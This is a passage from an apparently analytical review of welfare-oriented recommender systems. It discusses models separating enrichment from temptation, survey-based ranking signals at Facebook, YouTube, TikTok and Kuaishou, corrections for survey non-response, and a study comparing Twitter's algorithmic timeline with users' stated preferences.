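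If this user can study with probability $s$ and otherwise scrolls, the documentary gives an expected $9s + (1-s) = 1 + 8s$ and the drama gives 6. The greedy platform recommends the documentary when $s$ is above 62.5%.

The theorem requires nearly perfect information. The platform must know the enrichment and temptation of every item and every outside option, the user's weights, and how likely each outside option is. The only thing it doesn't need to know is which outside option the user has at the moment.

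The proof works because recommending one item now doesn't change what another will be worth later. An item the user declines remains available, and one they consume drops out, so delaying the best item gains nothing. The proof fails if a third documentary in a row is less enriching than the first, or if watching clips makes people want more of them.

### Estimating enrichment without perfect information

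Real platforms have to estimate these quantities. Anwar and colleagues represent each user and item by short vectors, one pair for enrichment and another for temptation, and multiply each pair to get $u$ and $v$. One component of each item's vectors applies equally to every user, so a film can be enriching in general as well as for a particular user.

The data are the lists of items each user saw, what they picked, and their ratings. The fitting procedure adjusts all the vectors and both weights together. It penalizes errors in predicted ratings, and it is meant to penalize cases where an item the user passed over has a higher estimated choice score than the one they took. (The published formula for the choice penalty has the wrong sign, so anyone who followed it literally would reward these mistakes.)

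The platform can tell when a user chose something else but not what it was. Anwar and colleagues therefore assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which the procedure also estimates. They propose learning the average enrichment of outside options, $m$, from brief surveys about what people do off the platform. The expected enrichment from recommending an item is then

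$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}\right)u + \left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]m,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that $\Phi(\cdot)$ is the probability that the user accepts.

The result can depend heavily on the survey, because a one-point error in how people describe the rest of their lives can change the recommendation. With $\mu = 5.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the user accepts the documentary 14% of the time and the drama 76%. If $m$ is 5, the drama gives 5.8 and the documentary 5.5, so the platform should recommend the drama. If $m$ is 6, the drama gives 6.0 and the documentary 6.4, so the platform should switch to the documentary.

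The formula also treats the enrichment of outside options as independent of their choice scores, although enrichment is part of the choice score. If more appealing alternatives also tend to be more enriching, those that users choose over the platform's recommendation will be more enriching than average, and the platform will underestimate the benefit of letting users leave.

### Tests on simulated users

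Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. The weights were typically about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. Each user saw 15 items a round, selected at random for the first 25 rounds and by one of five algorithms for the next 50. Four of the algorithms were baselines that ranked items by enrichment alone, temptation alone, predicted ratings or predicted choices.

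In one scenario, the platform's items had an average enrichment of 10 and an average temptation of 0, while outside options averaged −5 and about 11.7. At a choice weight of 0.25, the average item scores 2.5 and the average outside option 7.5, so users tend to leave for something much less enriching. Ranking by choices or by temptation did better than ranking by ratings or by enrichment because it kept people on the platform. In the opposite scenario, outside options averaged 15 for enrichment and −10 for temptation. The average outside option then scores −3.75, so users usually choose the platform's items, although these are less enriching.

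The proposed algorithm gave users the most enrichment in both scenarios. It still did when it had to estimate everything from past data and the average enrichment of outside options, and when a few items were far more enriching or tempting than the rest. The paper plots the enrichment totals but doesn't give the exact numbers.

The perfect-information results largely follow from the theorem, since the simulated users behave exactly as the model says. However, the theorem covers a single recommendation, while the users saw 15 and picked the most tempting mixture on the list, which need not be the item the algorithm ranked first. The results with estimated values are more informative, because the procedure could have recovered too little of the true values to be useful. But they still depend on the assumption that people choose and rate by the two formulas.

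Anwar and colleagues also used about 32 million film ratings from 201,000 MovieLens users. MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from, so they constructed these sets of options. They sampled users and films, treated each of 25 ratings per user as a choice, and generated the recommendations that a ratings-based system would have shown at the time. If someone rated a film outside the sample, they counted it as an outside option. They set $\lambda^F$ to 1, reasoning that temptation doesn't affect ratings on a site that exists for rating.

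They fitted the model to these data, treated the fitted values as the truth and simulated 50 more rounds. Their algorithm again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by choices. The data contain real ratings but no real choices. A MovieLens timestamp shows when someone rated a film, perhaps years after watching it, so the estimated "temptation" partly reflects the order in which people remembered films. The experiment shows that the method can run on real ratings, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would benefit the people who gave them.

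### What ratings and choices leave open

Anwar and colleagues offer no identification proof, unlike the papers on the Twitter model and the model of return visits. The earlier calculation for the clip took the weights as known, but other weights can fit the same scores. If the platform assumes $\lambda^F = 1$ when it is really 0.8, it will put the clip's enrichment at 3.6 and its temptation at 8.9, which reproduce both scores exactly. The clip would then look better than an outside option worth 3, although its true enrichment is 2.

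The scale of the choice scores is also a problem, because choices show only which score is higher. Doubling every score, including those of outside options, leaves every choice the same but changes the clip's estimated enrichment from 2 to −1.4. The full model allows only a few dimensions of taste, which rules out some of these alternatives when there are many users and films, but nobody has shown that it rules out all of them.

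Ratings also come only from people who chose the item. Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 9 for a fifth of users and 2 for the rest, and a temptation of 1 for everyone. If the outside option has a choice score of 3, only the first group watches the film, so its ratings all reflect a score of 7.4, while the average across all users would be 2.9. Choice data partly correct this by showing that most people passed the film over. But the platform can't tell from a refusal whether the film lacked enrichment or temptation, and if it assumes the film lacked temptation, it will overrate the film for everyone who declined it.

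Even with known weights and complete ratings, the method treats whatever people value more in ratings than in choices as enrichment. Some of that may be prestige. A person who gives a slow Hungarian film five stars because they think they ought to admire it will be recommended similar ones. Asking people a month later which films they were glad to have seen would be a fairly easy check.

Anwar and colleagues limit the model to settings where users pick items themselves, so it fits a page of film posters better than a feed that plays one video after another. They also reject the charge of paternalism. They argue that any recommender has to decide which of a person's two selves to serve, and that users could make that decision themselves by choosing at the start between this system and one based on engagement. They expect everyone to choose theirs. That seems too confident, since someone may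 decide, after careful thought, that they want a film app only for silly clips after work.

### Regret in travel recommendations

A bad recommendation wastes more time and money when the user has to cross town for it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) defines the net utility of an outing as the enjoyment minus the time and money spent getting there. If a famous restaurant offers 8 units of enjoyment and takes 5 units of time and money to reach, its net utility is 3. A nearby café that offers 5 units of enjoyment and takes 1 unit to reach has a net utility of 4. Going to the restaurant is better than not going out, but the user's regret is 1, the difference between its net utility and that of the best alternative.

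Uğurel and Yabe propose two filters. One allows a recommendation only if its net utility is sufficiently likely to be at least zero, and the other only if its expected regret is small enough. If nothing passes, the system recommends nothing and people decide for themselves. This is a simpler way to get a student back to studying than recommending a documentary they won't watch.

They tested the filters on 250 simulated residents of a grid-shaped city, who went out after work for 60 days. The system learned from the first 59 days, and the comparison uses the results from day 60, averaged over five runs.

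| System | Mean net utility | Outings with negative utility | People worse off than without recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability filter (at least 60%) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender helped 43.8% of people and harmed almost as many. The regret filter reduced the share harmed by about a fifth and closed 53% of the gap in mean utility between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge. (The paper's text gives these figures as roughly 30% and two thirds, which doesn't match its tables.) The ranking of the systems stayed the same in 34 of 35 variations of the simulation's settings. In the exception, greater uncertainty about users' preferences made the regret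 filter perform worse than the standard recommender.

In practice, the system calculates regret only over the places on its shortlist, because it has no data on what people would otherwise have done. If the restaurant is the best place on the list, its estimated regret is zero, even if the user would have been happier at home or at a café the system has no record of.

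## Asking users inside the feed: surveys at Facebook, YouTube and other video platforms

Video platforms can pick viewers at random and ask them about something they have just seen, whereas MovieLens users choose which films to rate and when. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop where staff from seven large platforms exchanged knowledge with academics. Five of the platforms were already using surveys about individual items.

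The main advantage of surveys over buttons like Twitter's "See less often" is random selection. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use such controls, and some use them strategically, for instance by reporting posts they merely disagree with. Only a small random share of views leads to a survey, so a few very active users can't dominate the data as easily.

### From a question to a ranking

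Platforms usually start by showing a short survey to a small random sample of viewers. They correct the answers for differences in who received the survey and who answered it. They then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any video, and add the prediction to the ranking formula.

TikTok's system, which Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*, is a typical example. One survey asks whether the user liked a video they recently watched, with the options "I like it", "I don't like it" and neither. Another asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A neural network learns to predict the probability of each answer, and the new score is

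$$\text{score}(u,i) = \text{old score}(u,i) + \sum_k w_k\, P(\text{answer } k \mid u,i).$$

The weight $w_k$ would be negative for an answer like "I don't like it". TikTok still has to decide how much a predicted answer should count compared with a predicted like or share. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

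The prediction step is necessary because answers are rare. The Chinese app Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so nearly everything the ranking formula uses is a prediction.

### Correcting for who answers

*Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017), a survey of the encyclopedia's readers, distinguishes sampling bias from non-response bias. Sampling bias comes from how researchers select people, while non-response bias arises when some of the selected people are more likely to take part than others. The standard remedy for both is to give more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to answer.

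Suppose an app shows a survey after each of 10,000 views, half by heavy users and half by occasional ones. Heavy users answer 4% of the surveys they see, and occasional users answer 1%.

| | Surveys shown | Answers | "Satisfied" | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 | 200 | 160 | 25 |
| Occasional users | 5,000 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 250 people who answered, 180 were satisfied, or 72%. But each answer from a heavy user stands for 25 surveys and each answer from an occasional user for 100. The weighted share is (160 × 25 + 20 × 100)/10,000, or 60%. If the app also shows the survey to some people more often than to others, the weight becomes

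$$\frac{1}{P(\text{shown})\;P(\text{answers} \mid \text{shown})}.$$

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's version of this correction, developed on an unnamed large commercial recommender that may well be YouTube. Users answered roughly 2% of its surveys, and the response rate was higher where ratings were higher. A model trained on the raw answers would therefore learn mostly from satisfied people.

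Their neural network predicts the rating and the probability that the user will answer the survey. During training, the predicted probability determines how much each rating counts. Because 98% of surveys go unanswered, they trained the part that predicts this probability on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then rescaled its output to match the true response rate.

Very large weights make the estimates less stable, because someone who answers one survey in a thousand would count as much as 40 of the heavy users above. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore cap the weights at both ends, although this leaves some bias. In the example, a cap of 50 would move the estimate from 60% to about 67%, closer to the uncorrected 72%.

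In a test on live traffic, the correction reduced unsatisfying experiences overall. The reduction was largest among users who rarely answer surveys, while those who answer most often had slightly more unsatisfying experiences than before. A working correction should produce this pattern, because the old model had favoured the people who answered.

However, weighting can only correct for differences in the recorded features. Suppose that among the occasional users, satisfied people answer 2% of surveys and everyone else answers 0.75%. The 20 satisfied answers then come from 1,000 views and the other 30 from 4,000, so 20% of these views were satisfying rather than 40%, and the overall figure is 50% rather than 60%. The platform would record the same 250 answers in either case. To find out which is true, it would have to get answers from people who normally ignore surveys, for example by paying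 a random sample of them.

### Facebook's True Interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. It had presented the model more fully at the RecSys conference in 2025. Every day, Facebook asks viewers in a random share of sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to account for sampling and non-response, then converts them to yes or no.

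The User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model is a small addition to the main ranking model, which predicts outcomes such as likes, shares and watch time. UTIS combines those predictions with some features of the user's behaviour, the video and the user's interests to estimate the probability that the viewer would say the video matches their interests. The final ranking modestly boosts videos with high estimates and demotes those with low ones. Facebook also uses the model earlier, to decide which of a user's apparent interests to draw candidate videos from.

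Meta compared UTIS with the rule of thumb it had previously used to guess interests:

| | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were matches) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of actual matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as matches. Among 1,000 such videos, the earlier rule would label 369 as matches, 178 of them correctly. UTIS would label 411 as matches, 260 of them correctly, and miss another 133 matches. The earlier rule was a weak baseline, which makes UTIS look a little better than it should. Predicting "no match" for every video would have been right 61% of the time, more often than the rule was.

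UTIS nevertheless does well by industry standards. One platform at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers. Meta's figures imply a correlation of about 0.41 for UTIS and 0.14 for the earlier rule when predictions and answers are both reduced to yes or no.

In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Retention improved, and users saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

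The change in ratings is evidence that UTIS can find videos that people will rate highly, but it is slightly weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests, because non-response can bias even a randomized test. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that the people who answer may differ between the two groups even if the groups themselves are alike. Suppose viewers like half of the surveyed videos under both rankings, and normally answer 2% of the surveys. If the new ranking makes dissatisfied viewers answer only 1.8%, then 10,000 surveys bring in 100 good ratings and 90 bad ones instead of 100 of each. The share of good ratings rises from 50% to 52.6%, a relative increase of 5.3%, even though viewers like the same share of videos as before.

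Likes, shares and follows also rose. These increases in engagement show that the feed changed, but they don't show whether viewers thought better of it. Meta treats the gains in engagement and retention as further signs of success, but they make the test less informative about the company's priorities. Because ratings and engagement rose together, Facebook would have launched the change under either objective. Its decision on a change that raised ratings but lowered engagement would show which of the two it ranks by.

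### What the question asks

Asking whether a video matches someone's interests is also different from asking whether they are glad they watched it. Someone who loves cooking may give a dull recipe clip a 5 for matching their interests, and someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully give a poker video the same score. A person with no interest in bees may be delighted by a three-minute video about beekeeping.

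In *Retentive Relevance*, a second team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared this question with two others. They surveyed users of a large video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. One group rated how well a video matched their interests, another whether it was worth their time, and a third how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The team then tested whether the answers improved predictions of who would come back the next day, compared with a baseline that already used four weeks of engagement, same-day activity and details of the content.

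| Data used | Survey answers | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | – | 78.0% |
| Baseline and "match your interests" | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Baseline and "worth your time" | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Baseline and likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The effect is large for an answer about a single video, but it isn't surprising. Asking people whether they will go to the gym tomorrow probably predicts gym visits better than asking whether they enjoy exercise. This doesn't show that the question measures utility better. Users who find the feed hard to resist may correctly say that they are very likely to return, and the model will then recommend more of the same.

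The result also makes the retention gains from UTIS harder to interpret, because answers to the UTIS question added almost nothing to the prediction here. One answer about one video might be too little to detect an effect that builds up over hundreds of better-matched videos.

The team tested how people understood the question, providing the evidence about cognitive processes that the Twitter model lacked. Eight people thought aloud while answering, and nearly all distinguished between finding a video good and intending to come back for similar ones. Across types of content, users' answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "match your interests", so the three questions overlap, but a platform can't substitute one for another.

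Small differences in wording can matter as much. Participants at the workshop had often found large differences between answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and answers to a version asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that when a scale has five points, most people choose one of the top two. If 90% of videos get a 4 or 5, the scale hardly distinguishes a decent video from a wonderful one. YouTube once dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

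A company can also choose the wording to get the answer it wants. Several platforms tried different questions until they found one whose answers correlated with their existing quality scores. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues observe that an innocuous question found this way can justify a more controversial decision to demote content. The answers don't independently support the quality scores, because the company selected the question for agreeing with them, though the approach may still be a sensible way to reduce misinformation.

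### When a survey model relearns engagement

A survey model's inputs limit what it can learn from the answers. Suppose Facebook's main model makes identical predictions for celebrity gossip and repair tutorials, including the same chance of a like and the same watch time, but the user would say that 30% of the gossip and 70% of the tutorials match their interests. If the feed contains equal amounts of each, a survey model whose only inputs are those predictions must give both a 50% chance of matching. More survey answers wouldn't help, because the inputs are the same for both.

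Such a model can still be useful. The survey serves as its anchor variable, much as the "See less often" button did for Twitter, and shows how strongly each predicted action is associated with a good answer. But the model only combines engagement predictions in a better-informed way, so it misses whatever they leave out about the user's judgement.

Meta reduces this problem by giving UTIS features of the content and of the user's interests, which could distinguish gossip from tutorials. TikTok's model works mainly from learned descriptions of the user, the video and its author. Meta could fairly easily measure how much the survey contributes by training a second model on the same inputs to predict engagement, then comparing how well the two models predict survey answers that neither was trained on. The comparison with the old rule of thumb can't show this, because UTIS has richer inputs as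 well as survey data.

Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers about returning shared very little information with any single engagement signal, and took this as a sign that surveys reveal something behaviour doesn't. To use the answers in ranking, however, they had to predict them for everyone. They used a logistic regression whose inputs included predicted engagement, the user's engagement rates, past interactions with similar content, negative feedback and details of the video. Only the part of the answers that this model can predict affects the feed, and the part that behaviour doesn't reveal may be the hardest to predict.

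The team at least limits the damage from uncertain predictions. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that a user intends to return for similar videos, the adjustment to a video's score is

$$\begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38 \le \hat p \le 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38. \end{cases}$$

They chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would get a positive answer, and the lower threshold so that 60% of the demoted videos would get a negative answer. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a video at 0.8 gains 0.05, a video at 0.6 keeps its score, and a video at 0.2 loses 0.09. They left neutral answers out of training because including them made the predictor less accurate.

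In a 14-day test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%, while likes rose by 0.169%. Sessions per user increased by only 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The decline in complaints is the most encouraging result for users, and it is far larger than the gain in sessions per user. But negative feedback is also one of the predictor's inputs, so some of the decline could have come from using that feedback more heavily rather than from the surveys.

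### Kuaishou's separate pathway for answers

Another problem arises when a model learns from behaviour and questionnaires together. There are thousands of recorded actions for every answer, so the actions determine almost all of the changes to the model. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes Kuaishou's questionnaire system, EASQ, which addresses this by reserving a small set of parameters for the answers.

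The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". The answers train the reserved parameters and a small network that scores videos by satisfaction. The main ranking model can use the reserved parameters' output, but behavioural data cannot change those parameters. The main model is also trained on pairs of videos to rank the one with the better answer higher. The training signal is stronger when the main model's scores favour that video less clearly than the satisfaction network's do. Both networks keep learning as new answers arrive, but only the main model's score determines the feed.

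Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of a short-video platform, on 5.1% of the main traffic.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The satisfaction gains are several times smaller than Facebook's, but the two can't be compared directly because the questions, scales and earlier rankings differ. In both settings, forwarding changed more than satisfaction did.

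Kuaishou shows the questionnaire only after someone has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This ensures that people know what they are judging, but it leaves out every video they skipped right away. Bakhshi and colleagues also surveyed people about skipped videos. If a user skips nine out of ten political clips right away and is satisfied with the tenth, Kuaishou's survey data would make political clips look like a good choice for that user, and the model would have to learn from behaviour that they usually are not.

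To validate the survey answers, the Kuaishou team compared them with the same users' engagement. Engagement was above average on videos marked "Satisfied" and below average on videos marked "Dissatisfied", so it is unlikely that people were answering at random. But this agreement can't be the main argument for the survey, because its purpose is to correct what the platform infers from behaviour. The useful answers are those that contradict behaviour, such as "Dissatisfied" on a video that someone watched twice, and following up on some of them would have been more informative.

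Later work can easily go back to measuring engagement and call it satisfaction. In August 2026, *DrEM* (2026), a newer ranking method for short videos, outperformed EASQ in a seven-day test on what its developers call user satisfaction metrics: retention, viewing, and actions such as follows and comments.

### YouTube's stars

YouTube has used surveys in its recommendations for years. The company wrote in 2021 that its system first relied on clicks and added watch time in 2012, after it found that people were clicking through video after video looking for a tennis match that the titles had promised. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. It later concluded that watch time wasn't enough either, because people regret some of the time they spend watching.

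YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. If someone watches a 20-minute lecture they rate five stars and 40 minutes of clips they rate three, only the 20 minutes spent on the lecture count. As at Facebook, a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

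YouTube holds back some survey answers from training and compares the model's predictions with them. This is a good check on how well the model predicts the ratings of people who answer surveys. It can't detect errors about people who never answer, so the correction for response rates is also needed.

YouTube still uses surveys. Its help page *How YouTube recommendations work* lists them among the primary signals, and YouTube tells creators that one of the algorithm's two goals is to "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction." But according to the help page, homepage recommendations rely mainly on watch history.

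YouTube also openly overrides satisfaction in some cases, so it doesn't rank purely by utility. Its 2021 account gives the example of flat-Earth videos, which some viewers find very satisfying but YouTube doesn't want to recommend. For news and scientific topics, outside evaluators judge how trustworthy a channel or video is, and YouTube trains a model to extend their judgements to other videos.

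### Quality ratings and retention

Scores like those from YouTube's evaluators are quality ratings, which apply to an item regardless of who is watching. A platform can get them from paid raters, a model trained on their labels, or a simple rule, such as one that penalizes copied videos. Most participants at the workshop believed many quality ratings raise retention in the long run, even if engagement drops at first.

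In two experiments, ranking for quality reduced use at first but increased it later. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, which most affected clickbait and sites made mainly to display advertisements. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted trashy or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

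Both early results pointed in the wrong direction, and a company that decided after a few weeks would have kept the clickbait. The tests at Kuaishou (seven days) and Meta (14 days) may also have been too short to show how surveys affect retention. A feed that people rate more highly might keep them longer than an early test suggests, or its novelty might wear off.

Cunningham and colleagues still think the most promising near-term step for platforms is to use item surveys more widely, along with better quality ratings. Several companies told them that at least one of their survey models had correlated with long-term retention, though other models had not, depending on the survey's wording and how the company defined retention. In 2024 they knew of no clear public evidence of this. Results from Meta and Kuaishou have since provided some, but only over short periods.

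Changing how people feel about a platform as a whole is much harder. Two of the platforms had used surveys of overall satisfaction to evaluate their products, and most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably. Even Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it.

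The small effect on satisfaction seems to conflict with surveys from the same summer, in which many users said their feeds had got worse. Both can be right, because a comparison between groups measures only the effect of the ranking, while users comparing their feed with last year's also notice other changes. The ranking could also have harmed well-being without the comparison showing it. The group without the new ranking still read posts by publishers who were adapting to it, so any harm from angrier posts would have reached both groups.

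## Twitter's timeline tested against what users say they want

Companies that survey their users also write the questions and decide which results to publish. In February 2023, a team of academics outside Twitter ran a similar survey of its users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for people with the newest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked which ones they wanted to see. Smitha Milli had earlier worked on the model of Twitter notifications, but in this study the team judged the ranking by users' answers and inferred nothing from their behaviour. The team preregistered the study by publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

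### Two timelines for each person

The team recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each person installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets of their personalized timeline, so that nobody saw the tweets early. At the same time, the team collected the ten newest tweets from the person's reverse-chronological timeline. The team excluded advertisements. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines.

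The chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow. If someone follows many angry commentators, both their chronological and algorithmic timelines will contain angry tweets, and only the difference between the two comes from the algorithm. But accounts that post constantly fill up the chronological timeline, so it is not a neutral picture of what people want. Reuters and the New York Times appeared in it more than any other accounts.

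Participants then answered questions about each tweet from the two timelines, which were shuffled together. They rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. The last question was "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like [this]?", which they could answer with yes, indifferent or no.

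### Angrier politics, and a slight preference overall

Milli and colleagues give these shares in their supplement:

| | Chronological | Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets with an angry author | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: not wanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
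| Political tweets: not wanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Across all tweets, the algorithm raised authors' anger by 0.47 standard deviations and hostility to the other side by 0.24. For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.75 standard deviations. The changes look smaller on the original scale, which runs from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Average anger across all tweets rose from 0.35 to 0.55. That is almost half a standard deviation because the team measures effects against the variation between people's averages, which is small.

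Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading tweets selected by the algorithm. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because Twitter tests whether its rankings bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Users preferred the algorithm's tweets overall by only 0.06 standard deviations, although Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic timeline. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Judging by the other figures, roughly a quarter of the tweets in each timeline were political. If so, people wanted about 68% of the algorithm's non-political tweets, compared with about 63% of the chronological ones. The algorithm seems to have been fairly good at choosing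 non-political tweets, such as jokes and sport, but worse than chronological order at choosing political ones.

Elon Musk's tweets complicate this result. He wrote 1,387 of the roughly 17,300 tweets in the algorithm's timelines, or 8%, and 151 of the tweets in the chronological ones. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of what participants disliked came from that boost rather than from ranking by engagement. This could matter a lot because 77% of the participants leaned left. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey.

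As with Facebook's 2018 ranking, the comparison can't detect changes in what users post, which probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. It is also unclear whether the effect on feelings about opponents lasts. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and others on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

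### The same tweets in a different order

The team then used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. Each tweet scored 1 for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the timeline, with ties broken at random. This analysis was exploratory and not preregistered. In a variant, the team took half a point off any tweet that expressed hostility towards the other side. This deduction only affects the order of tweets that got the same answer, because a hostile tweet the user wanted still scores 0.5, ahead of any tweet that left them indifferent.

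The table shows how each timeline differs from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
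| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The improvement in the last row is expected, because the team sorted the tweets by the same answers it used to judge the result. A real platform would have to predict those answers and would make many errors. The other rows are more informative. Most of the extra anger and hostility in Twitter's ranking disappears when people get the tweets they said they wanted, so the extra can't simply be what they wanted.

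The exercise is closer to a filter than a ranking, because choosing ten tweets mostly meant dropping the ones a person hadn't wanted. The two timelines shared 2.35 tweets on average, so a typical person had about 18 different tweets and wanted about 11 of them. A platform picks from thousands of posts, and a user might want hundreds of them. Users' answers, with only three options, couldn't rank those hundreds, so the tie-breaking rule would determine much of the feed. In the variant, the researchers rather than the users chose that rule.

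A longer experiment suggests that people don't mind such a rule. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and promoted constructive discussion. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and in weekly surveys people reported enjoying the platform as much as before.

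### Fewer opponents in the feed

Ranking by stated preference reduced partisanship mainly by removing tweets from the other side. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, but barely reduced hostility towards the reader's opponents, which appeared in 33% of political tweets compared with 34% under Twitter's algorithm. Readers evidently didn't want to see their own side insulted but didn't much mind insults to the other. Ranking less hostile tweets higher when stated preferences tied halved hostility towards opponents to 17% of political tweets.

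Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, had shown left-leaning users more right-leaning tweets, which made up 16% of their political tweets, compared with 8% in the chronological timeline. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both. More exposure to the other side isn't necessarily better, however. The share of tweets that left-leaning users called "far right" rose from about 2% to 6%, and an algorithm that optimizes for replies may well select the opponents who annoy people most.

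Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where the feed favoured people's own racial or religious group more than their stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side is partly a deliberate choice. If so, a system that inferred considered preferences perfectly would still show people fewer posts from political opponents. That isn't an error when utility is defined as the user's own considered judgement, but it may still be bad for everyone else, since a democracy has some interest in voters hearing from each other.

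The loss might be smaller on a real platform. The algorithm had picked half of the tweets in the pool for their predicted engagement, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from opponents.

### Likes, replies and stated values

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 with what those users said they valued in life. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed, such as tradition, caring or protecting nature, and each user ranked the same 19 values. The posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The misalignment was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for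 Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

The users' own actions also differed:

| Correlation with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

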